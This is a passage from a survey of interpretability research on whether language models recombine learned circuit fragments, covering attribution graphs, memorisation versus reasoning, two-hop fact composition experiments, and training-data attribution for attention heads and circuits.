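The overlap was incomplete, however. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. English also seemed to be the default, since the shared features had stronger direct links to English words. To change opposites into synonyms, the researchers activated the synonym features at six times their normal strength, though the change began to work at about four times in every language. Such a strong intervention might override the ordinary computation, so it is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces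 the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations to see whether features were shared more widely. In the middle layers, a text and its translation activated many of the same features, while the features in the first and last layers were much more specific to one language. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

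### A direction for reasoning

If models both recall answers and work them out, the two processes might use different parts of the network. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a difference in the residual stream. They gave four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions that mostly required reasoning and questions that mostly required memory. At each layer they calculated

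r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions,

where the activity is the vector at the last token of the question. This direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and languages. The division was gradual, with programming tasks near the middle. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a correlation of 0.84 with a score from GPT-4o for how much reasoning the question needed.

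Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the model's activity while it answered. Shifting the activity towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of difficult reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral 7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. Shifting it the other way usually improved answers to memory questions.

Another comparison used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a public test, and versions of them with different numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the changed versions than on the originals, where a small push even improved results slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and partly relied on memory to answer them.

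The direction might represent only the kind of question the model has received. A mathematics problem differs from a history question in many ways, and any of them could contribute to r. The steering results show that the direction affects the answers, but not that it switches the model from one mechanism to another.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the components used for recall from those used for reasoning. Disabling the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were most active in recall lowered recall by 15% and hardly affected reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14%. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so an effect of this size may represent four or five answers. A model could also easily answer one of the reasoning questions from memory. The question stated that Paris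 is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in.

### Removing the parts that few examples use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided a model's parameters by how widely the model used them across its training data. They did this using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in some direction. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Directions with a low average are therefore likely to include those that serve only a few memorised examples.

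The researchers estimated the averages with a simpler method related to EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used to trace outputs. They then removed the low-curvature directions from MLP layers near the end of OLMo-2 7B and compared the edited model's results with the original's.

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
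| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

The model lost almost all its ability to recite but very little of its ability to reason logically. This is much stronger evidence that recitation is separate from the model's other processing than an experiment on 60 questions provides. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models reason by reciting passages that contain the reasoning.

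The results for mathematics are more surprising. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorised individual sums or used specialised directions for exact calculation. Heuristics like those that Nikankin and colleagues found would fit the second explanation, because each works for only a limited range of numbers.

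The edit removes anything that only a few examples use, which can include a general-purpose step that is rarely needed, so it doesn't cleanly separate memory from reasoning. Common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived, but accuracy on the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

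*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a related measure for image models, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image instead of the parameters. This helped to identify when a model had begun memorising its training data, but it could not show how many copies there were of an individual image.

### Memorised answers that still use the steps

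Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that even memorisation can depend on a reasoning circuit. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using training data in which 5% of the sums had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of each wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the network could reproduce these answers only by memorising them.

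The networks learned to add before they began to memorise the errors in their training data. After about 4,000 training steps, they gave the correct answers even to the sums that had wrong answers in that data. In the finished four-layer network, the researchers read out the most likely first digit after each layer. After the third layer, it was the correct digit for about half of the memorised sums and the memorised digit for only about a tenth. By the end of the fourth layer, it was almost always the memorised digit, so the network often computed the correct digit and then replaced it.

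A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. A network can memorise one of these wrong answers by linking the whole question to a name, without identifying the mentor. Yet when Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the residual stream, the network became considerably less likely to give the memorised wrong answer. The effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions, which suggests that the memorised answers also depended on other parts of the question.

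For addition, the researchers could see how individual neurons changed. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the network had memorised 6108. After memorisation, the neuron's activity on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, although its general pattern hardly changed. The network had stored the error as an exception to a heuristic it already used.

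These were small networks with deliberately false data, and most text that language models memorise doesn't contradict a rule. Still, the experiment shows that an intermediate step can be active, and even necessary, while the model gives a memorised answer. Finding "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin" in an attribution graph would not have been enough to rule out memorisation. The swap that changed the answer to "Sacramento" is much better evidence, because the new intermediate step implied that answer.

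### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In other cases, error nodes take up so much of the graph that researchers can't trace where an important feature came from. The published examples come from the successful cases. They show that a model can reuse steps, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

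The graphs also don't show why the model attends where it does. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it. The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the head attended to that place. The antonym example has the same gap, because the features for opposites work partly by changing what the attention heads read. This matters for recombination because a model needs some way to select which fragments to join, and attention may do much of the selecting.

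The replacement may also divide one step into many. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. So even if two graphs have no features in common, the model may be using the same step in both. Grouping features by hand can cause the opposite error by combining features that do different jobs.

Other researchers can now check the method on open models using the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version and applied it to GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Researchers had already identified neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those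 of earlier ones.

Goodfire found features that favoured larger numbers, and one of them also responded to prices and percentages, which again suggests a shared step. But the most influential feature favoured high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90, whereas the known neurons depended clearly on the starting year. The method found relevant parts of the mechanism but seemed to split the computation among them differently from the original network.

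Even a complete and accurate graph would not show how the model learned its steps. The model might have learned the lookup feature for 6 and 9 from ordinary sums and only later used it in citations, or it might have learned the feature from sums, citations and tables together from the start. Replacing the feature would change 1995 to 1998 in either case, so the intervention shows that the model uses the same step in different tasks, but not which examples it learned that step from.

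## Whether facts learned apart can be combined

Researchers who write a model's training data know which facts it has seen and which of those appeared together, information that circuit analysis lacks. If the model then combines two facts that never appeared together, it can't be repeating a combination it has read. Most experiments of this kind use two-hop questions. The experiments grew out of earlier work on real facts, where researchers didn't control the training data.

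### Real facts and their shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this in one forward pass, a model would have to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. To test the first step, the researchers compared descriptions of Wonder with descriptions of someone else and checked whether those of Wonder led to stronger recall of him in the model's internal activity. To test the second, they strengthened this recall and checked whether the model then made better use of what it knew about his mother.

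For some kinds of question, the models seemed to use the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts. Averaged over all kinds, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

A model can also answer such questions correctly by using shortcuts. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also what a model would guess from her name alone. The training data may also contain the answer to the whole question. According to Balesni and colleagues, a later study by Yang and others found that memorised answers could explain most but not all of the success on two-hop questions.

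In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tried to avoid shortcuts by combining facts that people have little reason to combine. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and a model's training data is unlikely to mention the two together. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. On the two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%.

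The two higher scores depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 46%. The filler contains no intermediate results and adds no layers, so it may help by giving the model more positions at which to look things up in parallel. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted every response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

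These results make it hard to argue that recent models only recall answers to two-hop questions. But they don't show what in training enabled the models to combine the facts, because nobody outside the companies that trained them knows how often each fact had already appeared as a step in another question.

### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues controlled this by inventing 693 triplets of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The models learned each fact from 30 differently worded questions and answers, with the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included two-hop questions, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, with answers both with and without written steps. This was meant to teach the models to combine such facts. For the other 243 triplets, the models learned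 only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the separate facts very well, but on the new two-hop questions they did no better than chance unless they could write out the steps. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the probability the models gave to the correct city, which was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers.

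The order of the layers might explain some of these failures, but the chance-level scores suggest that something else was also wrong. The second lookup can come too late, after the model has passed the layer that stores the second fact. If facts were stored in layers at random, though, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly.

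Balesni and colleagues tested this by forcing Llama 3 8B to store the facts in order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then trained all the layers on the two-hop questions. The probability of the correct cities rose slightly but stayed close to chance. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the middle person at layer 10. It learned to do this for the questions in its training data but not for new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the names.

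Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document, or when the researchers put them in the prompt among ten unrelated triplets. Neither result is strong evidence for recombination. If one document mentions Russ, Hay and Showing, the model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them, because its attention heads can get both from the text.

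Even joining facts in the prompt seems to take a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* reports a test in which models read three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". They then had to give Bob's birth year. The largest transformers in the test were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between. By contrast, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow three links perfectly through tables in its prompt if the prompt repeated the problem.

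The strongest positive result is still the experiment with Nadia, in which the model had to join an invented fact to a real one about Scala. The model scored about 20%. Even perfect joining would have scored only about 65%, because the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a single real fact made such a difference.

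### How small networks learn to combine facts

Experiments on small networks offer a possible explanation. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, a team at Ohio State University trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about an invented world, 20 for each of 2,000 items. The training data included every fact by itself, along with many two-hop combinations of facts drawn from 95% of the total. The other 5% never appeared in a combination.

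After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training data right but at most 9.2% of new combinations from the larger group. The researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these combinations became almost perfect. After two million steps, it had still not learned to combine facts from the smaller group.

The delay depended on the number of combinations per fact, and hardly at all on the total amount of data. With 18 combinations per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, each middle person appeared in at most one two-hop fact, so training may have done little to favour a general way of combining facts.

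The Ohio State team looked for what had changed inside the network by replacing its activity at particular points with activity from a slightly different question. They found a two-stage circuit. For a question like "When was Barack's wife born?", the first five layers derive "Michelle" from "Barack" and "wife", and the last three derive 1964 from "Michelle" and "born". The intermediate result, "Michelle" in this example, had very little effect on the answer while the network was only memorising, but its effect grew as the network began to generalise.

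As in Johnston and colleagues' small models, the second stage needs its own copy of the facts. Training stores a fact there only if some combination uses it as the second step. The facts in the smaller group were never combined during training, so the network stored them only in its lower layers, where the second stage could not use them.

The same team's results on another task support this explanation. When a network had to identify the older of two people, it could look up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and then compare them. It did not need a second copy, and it succeeded even with people it had never compared in training.

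### A new fact can come first but not second

The Ohio State team tested the smaller group with questions that combined two facts from that group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and also tested questions that combined one fact from each group. The table compares an ordinary network with a looped one, which runs the same four layers twice.

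| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training combinations | Used in training combinations | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Never combined | Used in training combinations | Succeeds later in training | 97% |
| Used in training combinations | Never combined | Near chance | 97% |
| Never combined | Never combined | Near chance | 84% |

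An ordinary network could therefore use an uncombined fact, one it had only seen on its own, as the first step but not as the second. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) had found the same order. The network first memorised, then managed new combinations of familiar kinds, and finally managed combinations whose first fact was uncombined. There too, it always failed when the second fact was uncombined.

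Zhang and colleagues attribute the successes to how the network represents the middle item. They took the network's layer-5 vector for an item such as "Michelle" from one fact and inserted it while the network processed a question that led to Michelle through a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct if the vector came from a fact that training had combined with others, and accuracy on new combinations of such facts rose at the same time. Later still, vectors from facts that training had not combined also worked, and the network began to use those facts as first steps. The network had evidently come to represent Michelle in the same way whichever fact led to her, as the recombination argument requires. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy, so the network depended on it.

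The failures occur because the upper layers don't learn to look up facts. When a network learns separately that Michelle was born in 1964, the lower layers can find the year from the word "Michelle", and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The upper layers therefore aren't trained to find 1964 from an internal representation of Michelle. Consistent with this, a simple linear formula predicted the final layer's activity from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

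Zhang and colleagues tested their diagnosis by training only the upper layers on the uncombined facts, which they presented as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the kinds of two-hop question the network had been failing, even though this training contained no two-hop questions. The looped network needs no such extra training, because the same layers learn a fact from words and use it in the second step. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary sentences, looped networks scored between 62% and 79% on the kinds of question where ordinary networks fail.

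These results relax one of the conditions that Johnston and colleagues set out for two linked stores. If training continues long enough, the first fact need not have served as a first step before, but the second fact must still have served as a second step.

They also match most of what Balesni and colleagues found. Nadia's favourite language was a new first fact, but the second was a real fact about Scala that the model had probably used as a second step many times. With the invented couples, the model had never combined the second fact with another. Forcing the birthplaces into later layers put a copy in the right place, but during training the model had only retrieved that copy from the written name "Hay". The internal result of looking up Russ's spouse may have had a different form.

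### How pretraining could prepare a model for new facts

A large language model has an advantage over these small networks because it has been trained on trillions of tokens before it learns a new fact. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose that this earlier training builds components that let the model draw conclusions from facts it learns later.

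Suppose the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and someone then asks what language people speak in his city. On their account, three groups of components work together:

- Informative components store the new fact, as changes to their parameters.
- Upstream components read the question and pass on a representation of John Doe, which brings up "Tokyo" from the informative components.
- Downstream components take "Tokyo" and produce "Japanese".

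When the model learns where John Doe lives, only the informative components have to change. The upstream and downstream components, which Feng and colleagues call extractive structures, are already there. In the recombination argument, the new fact is one fragment and the step from Tokyo to Japanese is another.

Feng and colleagues propose that such structures form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If it has learned that Ann lives in Paris and is then trained on text saying that people in Ann's city speak French, "Paris" is already available inside the network. A gradient step can strengthen the components that turn "Paris" into "French", and these will also work for other people who live in Paris. If the model is trained on the language before it has learned where Ann lives, it has no "Paris" to build on and can only learn a direct link from Ann's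 city to French, which doesn't help with anyone else.

This leads to the unusual prediction that the order of the training data matters even when its content is the same. Feng and colleagues tested this by continuing the training of OLMo-7b, Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b. The models failed to generalise when all the facts came after their consequences. In a second test, they used arithmetic on the parameters to transfer newly learned structures, and the model then predicted the consequences of counterfactual facts.

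The order effect is difficult to explain if models only store examples, because the same examples were present either way. It also counts against the idea that these models had a fully general method for joining facts from the start, since the order would then not have mattered. Ordinary pretraining probably meets the ordering condition easily, because common facts appear repeatedly, both before and after their consequences.

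Feng and colleagues also tested new facts as second steps. They taught OLMo-7b who the mayor of Tokyo was, then asked it for the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple. The small networks had failed to generalise when the new fact came second, but OLMo-7b succeeded. The layers seem to matter in the expected way. Training only the early layers helped with new first facts but not new second ones, and training only the late layers did the reverse. Ordinary training changes both sets of layers, so a pretrained model can store a new fact in both.

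This success is limited, because it was measured by the average rank of the correct answer among all possible answers. The correct mayor moved up the ranking but may often not have come first. Still, the result suggests that the strict failure in small networks doesn't fully carry over to large ones. Tokyo may also have been easier for the models to use as a middle item than an invented person such as Hay, because pretraining data contains many sentences that lead to Tokyo and many that start from it.

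*Feature Resemblance* (2026) supports this suggestion with a proof about a simplified model. The model could join two facts only if its training included identity examples, which map the middle item to itself, as in "Tokyo is Tokyo". These examples make the model's representation of Tokyo as the output of one lookup resemble its representation of Tokyo as the input to the next. Without them, the model learned all its facts but could not join any. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that the same small addition to the data enabled a standard transformer to make new combinations, and that pretraining already seems to give real language models something similar.

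However, the 2025 paper concludes that the networks tended to go directly from the question to the answer, rather than looking up the middle item and then using it to look up the answer. The middle item had still shaped what they learned.

### Facts that join during training

If a network can skip the middle step, some of the joining may take place before anyone asks the question. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* develops this idea by comparing two ways to store which items belong together. In both, every item u has a vector Φ(u), and the score decides whether the model gives v as the answer to u:

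associative memory: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W works as a table of the pairs that occurred together in training. Geometric memory stores facts in the positions of the vectors instead of in a table, and the vectors of related items point in similar directions.

Suppose two paths, A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3, lead from the centre of a map, and the training data lists only which points are neighbours. In geometric memory, training pulls A3 towards A2 and A2 towards A1. All three may end up near (1, 0), and the points on the other path near (0, 1). The score is then close to 1 for A3 and A1, and close to 0 for A3 and B1. The model can determine in one step that A3 is on the path that starts with A1, although no training example contained both points. With a table, it would have to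 look up A2 from A3 and then A1 from A2.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on much larger maps of the same shape, some with 50,000 points. They trained networks to memorise every pair of neighbouring points and, for 75% of the paths, to name the first point when given the last. On the remaining paths, some of which had ten steps, accuracy was well above chance, and in some cases 100%. A chain of ten lookups would be very difficult to learn here, because the training gave no feedback on the points in between.

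The vectors had the predicted arrangement, with the last point of each path closest to the first point of the same path. This happened even when the networks trained only on neighbours, which did not require them to learn about whole paths. When the researchers froze the vectors, so that no such arrangement could form, the networks failed at the task.

The Ohio State team found something similar in a harder version of their comparison task. The training data left out certain people's ages and gave only how they compared with people whose ages were included. If Cara is older than Ann, who is 30, and younger than Ben, who is 32, she must be 31. The network compared pairs of such people with 99.3% accuracy, while guessing would give 33.3%. The researchers found values for most of the missing ages stored inside the network. It had worked them out from scattered examples during training, so it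 only had to look them up when answering.

Geometry could also explain the result with Nadia. Learning that her favourite language is Scala might move her vector towards Scala's, and so towards things associated with Scala, such as its release year. The failure with two invented facts is only limited evidence against this account, because a short period of extra training may not be enough to form the geometry. On a tiny map, networks built a table in two training steps but took about 100 to form the geometry. On the large maps, the networks also had to be trained on each pair of neighbours in both directions, whereas Balesni and colleagues taught each fact in one direction.

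But closeness alone isn't enough to answer most two-hop questions. Bob's mother's boss and Bob's boss's mother are both two steps from Bob, and a model has to identify which one the question is about. In the Ohio State team's invented world, up to 400 items were two steps away from any given item, and only the two relations in the question identified the right one. A geometry would need to represent the relations as well as the distances. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this kind of reasoning is limited to symbolic tasks.

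The small networks that learned to combine facts used a middle item to answer, since damaging its vector damaged the answer. The swap from Texas to California gives similar evidence for a large model. How the model gets to "Texas" is less clear. If training has already placed the vector for Dallas close to those for other Texan things, the model may get "Texas" from that vector's position without a separate lookup, and then use it in an ordinary second step.

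### The version of the recombination view that survives

Ordinary transformers that answer in one forward pass cannot always combine two facts they have learned. This contradicts the simplest version of the recombination view, which holds that a model can combine any two facts it has learned because all its circuits share the residual stream. Models that had learned two invented facts almost perfectly could not combine them at all, and small networks failed in the same way after two million training steps. Like the transformer trained on invented grammars, they could do each step but not one after the other.

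A narrower version fits the evidence much better. A model can combine two facts learned apart if its later layers store the second fact and can read the middle item in the form the earlier layers give it. Training on other combinations can produce both conditions. The model can then answer many questions that require combinations it never saw, including some about facts it learned only later. Stored examples can't explain this, because the researchers wrote all the training data for the small networks and did not include the new combinations. The failures rule out a fully general rule for combining facts, although the looped networks came close to having one.

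The narrower version also has to allow for facts being joined during training. Where items form a simple pattern, training may bring the representations of related items so close together that the model doesn't need a chain of circuits to connect them. The output would still combine facts from separate examples, but the forward pass would contain no middle step, so trying to ablate or swap one would have no effect.

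If this version is right, new first facts should be easier to use than new second facts. If a town called Millbrook were founded in Texas, a model that learned only the town's location should often be able to name its state flower immediately. If Texas replaced the bluebonnet with another flower, a model that learned of the change might give the new flower when asked about Texas but still answer "bluebonnet" when asked about the state that contains Lubbock.

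## Whether circuits are distinct units with traceable origins

The recombination view is right only if a model contains distinct circuit fragments that come from different parts of the training data. Interventions such as Lindsey and colleagues' swaps can show that a model reuses a step, but not which training texts the model learned it from.

### Tracing an attention head to its training data

Influence functions usually estimate how one more copy of a passage would change the probability of an output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead estimated how the extra copy would change what a single attention head does.

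They studied two kinds of head that together continue repeated text. Suppose "Zorald Pfaff" appears in a document and "Zorald" later appears again. A previous-token head has marked "Pfaff" as the word that came after "Zorald". An induction head looks for this mark and copies "Pfaff" to the output. To trace an induction head, the researchers went through three steps:

1. Generate sequences in which a random block of tokens repeats, so that familiar phrases can't help.
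2. At each repeated token, find the token that followed it the first time, and measure how much the head raises that token's score.
3. Estimate how each training sample would change this measure, counting only changes to the head's own parameters.

For previous-token heads, they measured how much attention each position paid to the one before it.

The researchers tested the estimates on four small models (14 to 160 million parameters) from Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They scored all the training data from the period in which the heads emerge, then repeated that part of training. In these repeat runs, the model either did not learn from the most influential samples or received extra copies of them. These samples made up at most 10% of the data.

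When the researchers retrained the models without the influential samples, the heads formed later or more weakly, and with extra copies they formed sooner. Removing the same number of random samples made almost no difference, and adding random samples did not speed up the heads' formation in the same way. Because the researchers retrained the models, their conclusion doesn't depend on the influence estimates being exact. They also partly avoided a known weakness of influence functions, which can miss examples that mattered early in training if applied only to a finished model.

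Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML files that repeated the same tags every few lines, LaTeX (the code mathematicians use to write papers), database rows, and nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because copying earlier text is an especially good way to predict what comes next in such samples.

To check that the repetition mattered rather than the content, Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text made induction heads 10% to 16% stronger by the end of the period in all four models. In the largest model, text based on its own most influential samples helped less, strengthening the heads by only 3%.

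*Patterning* (2026) reports a related result for a language model with 3 million parameters. Removing the induction pattern from the training data almost eliminated the model's internal response to it. Amplifying the pattern made the response rise earlier and more steeply.

### One head from a great many examples

No small group of samples was responsible for the heads in the Pythia models. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, so on average each had up to nine times as much influence as a sample outside that group. But the top 10% contains a very large number of samples, and models trained without the influential samples developed heads of about the same strength, only more slowly. When the researchers randomly ignored 95% of the samples for a time, the heads continued to grow.

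The timing of the samples hardly mattered. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, although the heads emerged quite suddenly. Samples from well before or well after the sudden change also worked when the researchers moved them into that period. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads develop through steady accumulation, and that repetitive text makes them emerge sooner.

The samples that helped one induction head usually helped the others too. In the smallest model, their effect on induction heads was about ten times their effect on other heads. The data therefore seems to build a general copying ability that several heads share.

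Circuits, at least general-purpose heads like these, are usually learned from many examples rather than one. An XML file and a string of nonsense train the same head, though they have only repetition in common. The recombination view can accept this if "separate examples" means separate groups of examples, each with a shared structure. Even a step as narrow as the one from Lubbock to Texas probably comes from many documents that state the same fact in different words.

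These results also make it hard to describe the heads as stored examples, because a head that learns from XML and then continues a random sequence of tokens isn't recalling a passage. Such a head could still help a model recite a memorised passage.

The method misses indirect effects that matter for recombination. An induction head uses the result of a previous-token head, so text that strengthens the previous-token head also helps the induction head. The induction head's influence score leaves this out because it counts only changes to that head's own parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan explain that including the earlier head would make it impossible to tell the direct effect from the indirect one. They also applied the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters, but retraining those would have been too expensive, so they provide only lists of influential samples for them.

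### Tracing a learned policy

This method needs a component whose job researchers already understand. For most behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request, nobody knows the full circuit. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead used a weighted sum of 75 features from one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fitted to predict how likely the model was to refuse. They call the set of weights a symbolic policy.

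They then took 200 examples of the kind developers use to train a model's behaviour, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they simulated a single gradient step and estimated how the weights would change. Many examples affected several features at once, and some had their largest effect on features they were not meant to change. Retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

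The formula is a rough summary of what the model does. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common answer. It did better on a balanced set of harmful requests, scoring 63.9% where chance would give 50%. One feature responded both to requests for conspiracy stories and to harmless tasks involving company email subject lines, but the formula could give it only one weight. The method may be useful for choosing training data, but it reveals much less about the origin of a circuit than the experiments on induction heads do.

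### Circuits that recur and circuits that differ

To trace a fragment's origins, researchers first have to identify the fragment. Li and Subramani studied how well current methods do this in five models. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of units that mattered most to the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of its examples.

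They asked how much of each example's circuit was also part of the task's circuit, and whether disabling a task's circuit hurt performance on that task more than disabling another task's circuit did.

| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
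| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The difference is small at the coarse level because the tasks' circuits overlap so much. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP layers. At the fine level, a circuit is clearly specific to its task but covers very little of what happens on any one example. Features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

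The circuit found for a task also depends heavily on how the importance of components is scored. The researchers used two scoring methods, and the contrast in the table appeared with both. But the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in at least one of the circuits. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the first method, overlapped by 0.56.

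The recombination view requires something between these two levels, a fragment that appears in some computations but not others. The study could easily have missed such fragments because of its 50% threshold. Suppose the 1,000 examples of a task fall into five equal groups, each with its own set of neurons. Each neuron would then matter in only 200 examples, below the threshold of 500, and the measured recurrence would be zero. Arithmetic heuristics are a real case, because each one applies to many sums but not most. The low figure for neurons is therefore weak evidence against reusable fragments, but it does suggest that "the circuit for a task" is the wrong unit to look for.

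### One circuit that contains two mechanisms

A circuit can also look like a single mechanism when it is two. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which a model reads sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one of the boxes contains.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition reproduced 92% of the model's normal performance on addition but did worse on entity binding than no circuit at all. The circuit for entity binding reproduced 60% of normal performance on its own task and only 12% on addition. When the researchers ran the same search on an equal mixture of both tasks, they found one circuit that reproduced 92% of normal performance on addition and 70% on entity binding.

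This circuit is good by the usual standard, but its connections suggest that the two tasks don't share a mechanism. Of those connections, 28% were in both of the original circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. Someone who didn't know about the mixture might conclude that the tasks do share a mechanism. Across all the pairs of tasks, models and methods in the study, 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of the two task circuits. Mondorf and colleagues merged circuits deliberately, but here the merging was a by-product of the search procedure.

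The same thing can happen within what people consider one task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, one circuit worked for both variants but the other did not, and in seven pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list reproduced 93% of normal performance on that item but only 27% on the eighth.

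This is a serious problem for anyone looking for recombination. A search over questions about Dallas and Lubbock could return a single circuit containing both a memorised shortcut and a two-step route, and it would score well on both cities. The researchers therefore suggest grouping examples before the search by which connections matter for each one. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

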